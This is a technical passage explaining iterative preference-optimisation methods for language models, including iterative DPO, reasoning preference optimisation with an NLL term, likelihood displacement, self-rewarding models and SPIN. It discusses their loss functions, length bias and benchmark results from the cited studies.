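The usual rule pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, so drawing more samples raises the reward of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 in a single round of DPO on four Llama and Mistral models, and performance on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or declined.

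To find out why, they drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their rewards. They selected the responses closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$, along with the best and the worst, and trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven. The best results mostly came from pairing the response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ with the one at $\mu - 2\sigma$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about three points more than pairing the best with the worst.

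Narrow pairs did much worse. Training the same model on responses at $\mu + 2\sigma$ and $\mu + \sigma$ gave only 34.63%. When the best response was paired with the one at $\mu + 2\sigma$, the training loss hardly fell, which suggests that the policy could not distinguish the two. In the wine example, a pair of B and A would have the same weakness and could mainly teach padding.

Pairing the best and worst of 200 samples gave the lowest training loss, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. An extreme failure may be so easy to recognise that the policy learns little from it about ordinary mistakes. This would also explain why pairing the best with the worst works when there are few samples. If rewards are normally distributed, the best and worst of 5 samples lie on average $1.16\sigma$ from the mean, while those of 200 lie $2.75\sigma$ from it.

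They solved this by using the worst of 5 random samples as the rejected response and the best of all $N$ as the chosen one. Performance then improved as $N$ grew, up to a point. They describe the worst of 5 as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but on average it is closer to $\mu - \sigma$, so the exact position probably matters less than avoiding the extremes. They did not test whether the rule holds over several rounds.

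With an answer key, developers can also get more pairs from each prompt by pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, instead of picking one of each at random. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports no substantial difference between the two methods.

The simple rule of pairing the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one is still in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage that followed this rule, with a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, scoring most responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. Because whole-number scores often tie, the developers chose at random among the tied responses and allowed up to two rejected responses per prompt.

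### Keeping or resetting the reference model

Xiong and colleagues, and later Dong and colleagues, used the SFT model as the reference in every round. Other versions use the policy from the previous round. The difference follows from the form of the best policy for the RLHF objective, which is the reference distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose that the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum. With a fixed reference, the target is the same in every round. With a reset reference, each round multiplies the previous policy by the same factor, and after $T$ rounds

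$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(T\,r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ then have the same optimum as one round with $\beta = 0.033$. Each round limits the change, but the overall constraint weakens with every round, and eventually the reward dominates.

The weights of the pairs show the same effect. If earlier rounds have multiplied the probability ratio of the chosen to the rejected response by $e^{25}$, a fixed reference gives $\beta\Delta = 2.5$, and the pair has about 15% of the weight of a pair at $\Delta = 0$. Resetting the reference returns $\Delta$ to zero, so training pushes the two responses apart with full weight again.

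This argument favours a fixed reference when the reward model is imperfect, but training doesn't have to restart from the SFT weights each round. Dong and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy while keeping the SFT model as the reference, which halved the training time without making results worse. Wolf and colleagues had found it safer to restart from the SFT policy. Dong and colleagues also kept training on pairs from all earlier rounds, which may have made continuing safer.

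On maths problems with an answer key, keeping the reference fixed can be riskier than updating it. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, models trained by online DPO with a fixed reference sometimes collapsed into very short responses, and accuracy fell. At the start of training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct than its longer ones, so the pairs favoured short responses. It is unclear why a constraint to the starting model failed to prevent the collapse. When the researchers updated the reference together with the sampling model, training remained stable and responses gradually became longer. All their chat experiments used a fixed reference, so there is no direct comparison for chat.

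### How often to draw new samples

A round can last for thousands of updates or just one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* varied the number of updates per round while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For maths, the researchers used the NuminaMath problems, checked answers with a program, and paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For chat, they used 1,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT, and paired the response that a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They also trained with GRPO on both tasks.

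| Algorithm | Updates between refreshes | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On maths, any amount of refreshing clearly beat offline DPO, and the differences among the other methods were within the margin of error. Refreshing every 100 updates was enough. On chat, more frequent refreshing made a clear difference on Arena-Hard but not on AlpacaEval 2, and GRPO was ahead of online DPO on one benchmark and behind on the other. The judges were different versions of GPT-4, which may partly explain why results differed between the benchmarks. These results give little reason to prefer either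 algorithm.

Some of offline DPO's deficit on chat could come from repeated responses instead of stale ones. With batches of 32, one pass over the 1,000 prompts took about 32 updates, and training ran for up to 1,500, so the offline version saw the same few responses many times.

The experiment also has no setting that matches the usual form of iterative DPO. A hundred updates on maths cover 6,400 problems, whereas the first round in *RLHF Workflow* uses 20,000 prompts and takes about 310 updates (two epochs in batches of 128). Later rounds are longer because they include the earlier pairs. It is therefore unclear how much performance such long rounds lose. Their practical advantage is that developers can generate all the responses for a round in parallel, since the sampling model stays the same.

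Training on chat alone, with the reward model as the only source of feedback, lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. The reward model's scores didn't measure maths ability, and training on them apparently did little to preserve it. Training on both tasks at once, with the answer key for maths and the reward model for chat, raised accuracy to 57.3%, close to the result of training on maths alone.

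### Length bias

This loop most often exploits its reward model by producing longer answers, because reward models often score them higher. In the wine example, B scores higher than A although its advice is no better.

Dong and colleagues measured this bias by sampling several responses to each of 2,000 prompts and calculating the correlation between length and score within each prompt. It averaged 0.19 for UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for their own reward model, possibly because the preferred responses in some of its training data were shorter. Even small correlations produce a length gap when each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. If lengths and scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 8 responses is longer than the lowest-scoring by an average of 0.54 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.19, and by 0.17 at 0.06. Training on these pairs teaches the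 policy to write longer responses, and the next round samples from that policy.

In the 3-billion-parameter experiment by Xiong and colleagues, the average output length rose from 161 after the first round to 243 after the second and 263 after the third. Since UltraRM-13B supplied both the labels and the final scores, length probably accounts for part of the improvement. Length can't easily explain the whole advantage over offline DPO, whose responses were almost as long, at 241. In a separate run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds was 30.49%, or 24.17% with length control.

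The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward before choosing the pair. Dong and colleagues tested

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda |y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response. With $\lambda = 0.005$ per token, A's score falls to 1.65 and B's to 1.40, so A becomes the chosen response. D, at −0.80, remains the rejected one. But $\lambda$ is hard to set. At 0.02, the one-line answer C comes first, with 0.6 against 0.3 for A, and the policy would learn to leave out useful steps.

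Developers can also put the penalty into the DPO loss. If the policy should maximise $r - \lambda|y|$ while the preference labels follow $r$, the derivation of DPO gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \lambda(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big].$$

When the chosen response is longer, the added term now supplies part of the required margin, so the pair has less effect on training. For B over D and $\lambda = 0.005$, the term is 0.8, which lowers the pair's initial weight from $0.5\beta$ to $0.31\beta$. The pair is unchanged, so the policy still learns from B's padding, but more slowly.

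Filtering pairs by length needs no penalty constant. The LLM-jp-4 developers excluded every pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This rule would remove the pair B and D, and the prompt would contribute no training data unless the developers picked another pair. Smaller length differences remain, and they can still add up over several rounds if the chosen response is usually the slightly longer one.

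*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* leaves the pairs and the loss unchanged. It lets responses get longer during chat training, then selects the checkpoint with the highest length-normalised reward on held-out prompts. This avoids the worst checkpoints, but the policy still learns from a reward that favours length.

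## Pairing right and wrong solutions: iterative reasoning preference optimisation

Repeated rounds of DPO against a reward model raised chat scores in *RLHF Workflow* but barely changed maths scores. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, describe the same pattern in other iterative methods of the time, some of which made reasoning worse. They kept the repeated rounds but replaced the reward model with an answer key, so every preference pair consists of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. They also added an NLL term on the right solution to the loss, and this term proved essential on maths problems.

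### One round on GSM8K

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, and used the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. Each round has five steps.

1. The current policy writes 30 solutions to each problem, each with reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. A program compares the final answers with the key and sorts the solutions into a winning set and a losing set. Only an exact match counts as right.
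3. The human-written solution from the dataset joins the winning set, so this set is never empty.
4. The developers go through both sets in parallel and pair the solutions in order, returning to the top of a set when it runs out, until they have 10 pairs. A problem with no wrong solution drops out.
5. They continue training the current policy on the pairs. A frozen copy of the policy from the start of the round serves as the reference model.

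In the train problem from the first section, A, B and E reached the right answer and C and D did not. If we leave out the human solution, the first six pairs would be A–C, B–D, E–C, A–D, B–C and E–D, and then the pairs repeat. E, the lucky guess, is the winner in a third of these pairs. If the policy never solves a problem, the human solution is the only winner and appears in all 10 pairs.

This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. Training in each round used only that round's pairs and ran for at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs each. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 in the first two rounds to 1.3 in the last two to get enough wrong solutions from a model that was making fewer mistakes.

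### The DPO plus NLL loss

With $\pi_t$ for the policy at the start of round $t$, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_l \mid x)}\right) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

The first term is the DPO loss. The second is the NLL of the right solution divided by its length in tokens, $|y_w|$, so that long solutions don't dominate. Pang and colleagues tried four values for each constant and chose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

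The DPO term depends only on the gap between the two solutions' log-probabilities. The table compares two ways of widening that gap by 8, for a hypothetical right solution of 100 tokens with an initial log-probability of −30.

| | Change in log-probability, right solution | Change in log-probability, wrong solution | DPO term | NLL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.300 | 0.993 |
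| Both fall | −2 | −10 | 0.371 | 0.320 | 0.691 |
| They move apart | +2 | −6 | 0.371 | 0.280 | 0.651 |

In the second row, the right solution is only about a seventh as probable as before ($e^{-2} \approx 0.14$), yet the DPO term has fallen from 0.693 to 0.371. It falls by the same amount in the third row, where the right solution has become seven times as probable. Only the NLL term differs between the two rows, and it is just 0.04 lower in the third. The total in the second row is still well below its starting value, so adding the NLL term doesn't rule out that outcome.

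The NLL term matters even though its weight is small. At the start, the DPO term pushes the right solution's log-probability up with a weight of $\beta/2 = 0.05$, and the NLL term adds only $\alpha/|y_w| = 0.01$. But the DPO term pushes the wrong solution's log-probability down with the same weight, so if both solutions open with the same words, those words cancel out of the DPO term. Only the NLL term then acts directly on the shared opening. The DPO term also weakens as the gap grows, whereas the NLL term keeps its weight. In this example, the two have equal weight once the gap reaches about 22.

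### How a right solution loses probability

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights, and $w = \beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ the weight of the pair, where $\Delta$ is the gap. A small training step of size $\eta$ then changes the right solution's log-probability by approximately

$$\eta\left[\left(w + \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\right)\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - w\, g_w \cdot g_l\right].$$

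Under DPO alone ($\alpha = 0$), the right solution loses probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, because pushing the wrong solution's probability down then lowers the right one's by more than the direct push raises it. In the example above, the NLL term raises this threshold to $1.2\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ at the start and to $2\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ at a gap of 22.

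Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the effect likelihood displacement and develop a theory of it in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss improves. It is benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They found catastrophic cases even when training on a single prompt with one-word answers. For OLMo-1B, a small open model, training to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply raised that of "Yes". An invented two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and a hidden embedding, which the network computes from the text so far. Suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never"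 and (−1, 0) for "Yes", where the first number stands roughly for negation and the second for emphasis. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, −1). The scores change in proportion to −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes", so "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden embeddings. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all tokens of the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

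$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

short for centred hidden embedding similarity. It has the same form as the condition on the gradients. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as if training could change each one freely, a strong simplification, but the score worked well in experiments. When Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 chat pairs with different scores, the chosen responses lost more probability the higher the group's score, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other predicted almost nothing.

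In their experiments, filtering the training pairs was a more effective remedy than adding an NLL term. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own responses. Both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, yet DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. An NLL term on the chosen response prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate further than the NLL term did.

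Razin and colleagues didn't study maths problems, so applying their findings to Pang's method is partly conjecture. Unlike two refusals, a right and a wrong solution at least differ in their final answer. But they often share most of their wording, and the score tends to be higher when the wrong solution is longer than the right one. The displacement is harmless only if the lost probability goes to other right solutions, and Pang's results suggest that it often doesn't.

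### Results on three benchmarks

The table gives test accuracy on GSM8K with one greedily decoded solution per problem.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| SFT on human solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the winning solutions (first round of STaR) | 65.2 |
| The same, with twice as much data | 66.9 |
| DPO alone, on the first round's pairs | 61.8 |
| SFT on the winning solutions, then DPO alone | 60.3 |
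| DPO plus NLL, round 1 | 73.1 |
| DPO plus NLL, one round with twice as many pairs | 74.8 |
| DPO plus NLL, round 2 | 78.0 |
| DPO plus NLL, round 3 | 81.1 |
| DPO plus NLL, round 4 | 81.6 |

Adding the NLL term to DPO raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the same pairs. DPO alone did worse than ordinary SFT on the human solutions. The log-probability of the right solutions fell during training with DPO alone, as the theory would predict, but rose with the NLL term. The gap between right and wrong solutions kept growing in both cases, so a developer who watched only the DPO loss would not have noticed the fall.

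Running SFT before DPO is no substitute for combining the two losses. SFT makes the right solutions more probable at first, but DPO then lowers their probability even faster. With the combined loss, an SFT stage beforehand made no difference, and the first round again reached 73.1%.

The row labelled STaR uses 30 samples per problem and no hints, so it is closer to rejection-sampling fine-tuning than to STaR's own procedure. If anything, this makes it a stronger baseline.

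Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | ARC-Challenge (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the winning solutions | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO alone | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the winning solutions, then DPO alone | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus NLL, round 1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO plus NLL, round 2 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
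| DPO plus NLL, round 3 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

On MATH, DPO alone did not improve the model, and applying it after SFT left the model worse than before SFT. On ARC-Challenge, DPO alone worked nearly as well as the combined loss, and the probability of the right solutions barely rose but did not fall. The NLL term therefore seems to help most where displacement is worst.

Taking a majority vote over 32 sampled solutions raised the final model's GSM8K score to 88.7% and the untrained model's to 70.7%. Voting helped the untrained model a lot, so some of the training gain on single answers comes from more reliably giving an answer the model already favoured. This doesn't explain the whole gain, because the trained model still scored 18 points higher when voting was used for both.

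### What the wrong solutions add

For a problem with solve rate $p$, the average gradient over right solutions is $\nabla p/p$, as in the section on rejection sampling. The same argument gives $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ for the average over wrong solutions. When a round starts, every pair has the same weight, so apart from the constant $\beta/2$ the average DPO step is the difference between the two:

$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)} = \nabla \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

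Training on pairs of right and wrong solutions therefore follows the gradient of the log-odds of success. For a single problem, the direction is the same as when training on right solutions alone, but the step size differs. At solve rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, training on right solutions alone multiplies $\nabla p$ by 1.1, 2 and 20, while training on pairs multiplies it by 11.1, 4 and 21.1. Adding wrong solutions barely changes the step size on the hard problem but greatly increases it on the easy problem, where a mistake is rare and so more informative. This holds only on average and at the start of a round, and the human solutions in the winning set make it slightly less exact.

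The results on the three benchmarks fit this reasonably well. After the first round of DPO plus NLL, the model made 25% fewer errors on ARC-Challenge than after SFT on the winning solutions, and 23% fewer on GSM8K, but only 1% fewer on MATH, where the initial model solved one problem in eight. This evidence is limited, because there are only three benchmarks and they differ in other ways too.

Pang and colleagues offer a more direct explanation for the weakness of SFT. When they trained only on winning solutions, the log-probability of losing solutions rose almost as much. This is plausible if winning and losing solutions share most of their text, because the model learns the format and typical phrasing of a solution along with the mathematics. Training on pairs can raise the probability of winning solutions without also raising that of losing ones.

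### Information from outside the model

The main external signal is the answer key, which every pair depends on. Pang and colleagues chose tasks with known answers partly because language models are poor at verifying reasoning. Later work kept the same loss but replaced the answer key with a majority vote.

On GSM8K, the winning solutions also included human ones. These probably matter little for problems that the policy often solves, where each is one winner among many. For problems that it never solves, every pair trains it to prefer the human solution, which is effectively supervised learning from people. Without a run that leaves out the human solutions, it is hard to tell how much of the 26-point gain depends on them. The MATH dataset has human solutions too, and Pang and colleagues say that most of the setup was similar. The MATH prompts also contained four worked examples, mainly to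 get the answers into the right format.

Pang and colleagues used labels in a third way, to choose when to stop training. On GSM8K, they set aside 1,000 training problems, picked the checkpoint that did best on them, and trained again for the same number of steps with those problems included. On ARC, they used the official development set for such choices. When training stops matters in an iterative method because a policy that overfits in one round also generates the data for the next.

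ARC comes closest to testing the answer key alone, since the dataset contains no human reasoning. Questions that the policy never answered correctly yielded no preference pairs. Checking the final answer is a weak filter on ARC because a random guess is right about a quarter of the time, and even a model that only guessed would almost certainly produce some winning solutions in 30 samples. Accuracy still rose by 8.9 points over three rounds.

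### Why the gains shrink

The four rounds on GSM8K added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. Pang and colleagues suspect that a model can learn only so much from a fixed set of prompts.

One cause is a shortage of mistakes. A problem produces pairs only if some samples are right and others wrong, and as the policy improves, it gets every sample right on more of the training problems. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. At 20 pairs per question, the third round learned from only about 250 of the 7,700 training questions. STaR has the opposite problem, since it runs out of new right solutions. A loop that needs both right and wrong solutions loses the problems the policy never solves as well as those it always solves.

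Raising the temperature produces more wrong solutions, but they aren't necessarily useful for training. A policy sampled at 1.3 makes errors that it would hardly ever make at 0.8 or with greedy decoding, so learning to avoid them does little to improve its normal output.

The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because on GSM8K the number of pairs stayed roughly constant while the gains shrank. By the fourth round, the policy had already trained three times on solutions to the same 7,500 problems. It could keep getting better at those problems without learning much that carries over to the test set, as happened to ReST-EM on APPS. The test problems it still gets wrong are also presumably the harder ones.

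Fresh samples from a better policy seem to help. Doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave 74.8%, while a second round gave 78.0%. But this control is weaker than it looks, because Pang and colleagues doubled the data by forming 20 pairs per problem instead of 10, which mostly recombines solutions already in the training data. Drawing 60 samples per problem would have been a fairer comparison.

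### Newer models and the cost of online training

Interest in the method revived in early 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 made online RL with rule-based rewards popular. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether older algorithms could do the same job by applying iterative DPO and RAFT to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a newer model already strong at maths. They used problems from MATH and NuminaMath and checked the answers with a program. RLHFlow's *Qwen2.5 7B DPO*, which documents one of the resulting models, describes the results as comparable to PPO's. That model had an SFT warm-up before the DPO rounds.

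Other comparisons disagree on this point. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, iterative DPO did worse than PPO and even RAFT on the same base model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, DPO with new samples every 100 updates matched GRPO on maths. How often developers refresh the samples and how they tune each method may matter more than the choice between preference pairs and policy gradients.

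The main argument for working in rounds is therefore lower cost. Pang and colleagues needed 225,000 solutions per round on GSM8K and could generate them all before that round's training started. They generated them on a single machine with eight V100 graphics processors, then trained on 64 of the newer A100s. Online RL can't separate generation from training in this way. With a fixed set of pairs, developers can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and then remove that model from memory.

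Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested right/wrong pairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen3 models. They used plain DPO without the NLL term, so the experiment is not a strict replication of Pang's. They ran four rounds with 40,000 problems per round. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for different numbers of samples per problem.

| Samples per problem | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
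|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 4 | 21.1 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 20.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| 2, plus a correction if both fail (PACE) | 22.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

Gains of two to four points are much smaller than the 26 points Pang and colleagues reported. Rao and colleagues attribute the small gains on Qwen3 to saturation, since its developers had already trained it heavily with RL. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen3-4B produced only about 9,000 pairs from 40,000 problems, even with 16 samples per problem, while the Llama model produced about 16,000.

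The Llama results should be treated with some caution. Rao and colleagues measured 29.0% on Math500 before training and at most 36.6% afterwards, whereas *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports 47.4% for the model before training. Different prompts or answer extraction could explain the discrepancy, and part of the gain from training may come from the model learning to handle the test format.

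Drawing more samples hardly helped, although 16 samples took five to six times as long to process as two. On the Llama model, accuracy with 16 samples fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. Rao and colleagues blame lucky guesses. Human experts checked solutions that had passed the answer check. On problems that needed two attempts to give both a right and a wrong answer, 28% of these solutions were false positives, compared with 49% on problems that needed five to eight attempts. Drawing more samples brings in more problems of the second kind. But when every run used the same 5,000 pairs, accuracy was 21.3% or 21.4% whatever the number of samples, so the harm from these extra problems must be small.

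PACE, Rao and colleagues' method, makes more use of failures. The policy writes two solutions. If both are wrong, PACE gives the policy one of them with the correct answer and has it rewrite the solution. PACE then removes the final answer from the rewritten solution and keeps the solution only if the policy, continuing from the remaining reasoning, reaches the correct answer again. The rewritten solution becomes the chosen response, and the failed attempt becomes the rejected one. This resembles STaR's rationalisation, but adds a check and keeps the mistake as training data.

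Fine-tuning only on the rewritten solutions lowered the Llama model's accuracy to 11.0%, well below the untrained model's, while training on the pairs raised it to 22.2%. Rao and colleagues conclude that the contrast with the wrong attempt is essential. A more specific explanation is that SFT trains the model to imitate the whole rewritten solution, including whatever is unnatural about text written with the answer in view. In a pair, most of that text also appears in the failed attempt and cancels, so the training signal comes mainly from the places where the two differ. Replacing the matched failures with random wrong solutions reduced accuracy to 19.8%, which fits this explanation.

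These pairs were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 between the embeddings of the two solutions. According to Razin and colleagues' theory, similar pairs are most at risk of displacement. The two findings may be compatible, because the measures of similarity differ, and general measures of textual similarity did not predict displacement in Razin's experiments. It would help to know whether the rewritten solutions gained probability during training.

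Rao and colleagues also deliberately replaced 20% of the answers in the answer key with 0. With 16 samples, the Llama model found a solution ending in the false answer for 28.1% of the samples counted, against 4.3% with two. Yet the run with two samples did much worse, falling from 20.0% to 12.7% over four rounds, while the run with 16 ended at 19.1%. They attribute this to too few usable pairs, but two samples had been enough when the key was intact. Errors in the key apparently do harm in some way other than by rewarding false answers, perhaps by making correct solutions to the affected problems the rejected half of a pair.

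## Letting the model judge itself: Self-Rewarding Language Models and SPIN

Pang and colleagues kept an answer key partly because language models are poor at verifying reasoning. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, though, and a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from the text the reward model was trained on. Two methods from January 2024 try to do without either. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had the policy score its own responses. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed SPIN, which always labels a response from an existing dataset as preferred to one from the policy, so it needs no scores.

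### One model as writer and judge

Yuan and colleagues first used SFT to train the pre-trained Llama 2 70B on two sets of examples. The first set contained 3,200 human-written responses from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people also ranked several responses to the same prompt. The second set contained 1,630 examples that taught the model to judge responses. To create it, Yuan and colleagues had a model trained only on the first set write a short justification and a score for each ranked response, then kept the judgements whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

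Each round then has four steps.

1. A language model writes new prompts in the style of the Open Assistant ones.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy reads each response together with a rubric, writes a justification and gives a score from 0 to 5. It does this three times per response, and the scores are averaged.
4. As in iterative DPO, the developers pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, drop ties and train the policy on the pairs.

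The rubric awards one point each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, usefulness, clear organisation in the style of an AI assistant, and expert, well-tailored content. No point explicitly requires the response to be correct.

The wording of the rubric greatly affects how often the model's judgements match people's. The model trained only on human responses ordered 65.1% of response pairs as people had when it used this rubric, which adds up points, but only 26.6% when it used an older one that described five quality levels. The lower figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because tied scores count as failures.

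### Results by round

The first DPO round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives win rates without length control.

| Training of Llama 2 70B | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Average response length | Agreement with human rankings (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human responses | – | – | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| SFT on human responses and judging examples | 9.9 | 1,092 | 78.7 | 60.3 |
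| First DPO round | 15.4 | 1,552 | 80.4 | 59.3 |
| Second DPO round | 20.4 | 2,552 | 81.7 | 57.7 |

The win rate doubled, but the responses also more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the improvement. They also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and later rounds did better against the SFT baseline. This supports the GPT-4 results, although the sample is small and the raters were the researchers.

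Judging accuracy also improved, which is more interesting because a better judge could supply better pairs in the next round. But 13.6 points of the rise came from training on judging examples filtered using human rankings, and the two self-rewarding rounds added only 3.0 points. Some of that gain could be chance, since the held-out set had only 541 examples. The new pairs contained hardly anything that looked like a judging task, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general.

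The method did little or nothing to improve reasoning. Over the two DPO rounds, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 4.4 points on ARC-Challenge. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades responses out of 10, scores rose from 3.83 to 4.17 for maths, code and reasoning, and from 8.55 to 9.10 for the other categories. Yuan and colleagues blame the Open Assistant prompts, few of which require reasoning. The rubric may be another cause, because a well-organised solution with a wrong answer can still earn most of the points.

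Later work tried to improve the judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also finds earlier self-rewarding methods weak at maths, and has the model judge solutions one step at a time. It describes another successor, by Wu and colleagues, in which the model evaluates its own judgements too, which somewhat improved their agreement.

Training on the winners alone did not improve the model. Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 responses with a perfect score to the SFT data, and the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%. It seems that the policy could tell its best responses from its worst, but that its best were not good enough to improve it through imitation.

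### What still comes from outside

The name "self-rewarding" suggests more independence than the experiment had. These inputs came from people or from other models:

- **Human-written responses.** The SFT stage used 3,200 of them.
- **Judging examples.** Human rankings determined which ones to keep. Without these examples, the model's scores mostly converged on 4, so most prompts ended in ties. The first round then yielded 541 pairs instead of 3,964, and the resulting models improved much less.
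- **The rubric.** People wrote it, and selected it after trying several others.
- **The prompts.** They came from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a fixed model that Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations. Yuan and colleagues did check that their own models could write new prompts, but only on 30 cases.
- **The choice of checkpoint.** Every 200 training steps, Claude 2, a model made by Anthropic, compared the latest responses to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint.

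If the policy had started to exploit its own scoring, early stopping based on Claude 2's evaluations could have ended the run before much damage was done. The experiment therefore can't show how the loop behaves without any outside check.

### SPIN: the dataset response always wins

SPIN starts from an SFT model and reuses the dataset it was fine-tuned on. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates one response to every prompt, which is paired as the rejected response with the dataset's response as the chosen one. The policy then trains on these pairs with what is effectively the DPO loss, using $\pi_t$ as the reference model.

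No reward is needed because the origin of a response determines its label. Chen and colleagues describe this as a game between two versions of one model. The old version generates responses meant to resemble those in the dataset, and the new version learns to distinguish the two. Because DPO expresses a reward through the policy's own probabilities, learning this distinction also changes what the new version writes.

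A short derivation shows where this process stops. Take two responses $a$ and $b$ to one prompt, one from the dataset distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ and one from the policy, without knowing which is which. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $a$ is the dataset's is

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(a)}{\pi_t(a)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(b)}{\pi_t(b)}\right).$$

The DPO loss has the same form, with $\beta \log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ in place of $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)$. It is lowest when the two agree up to a constant, which gives

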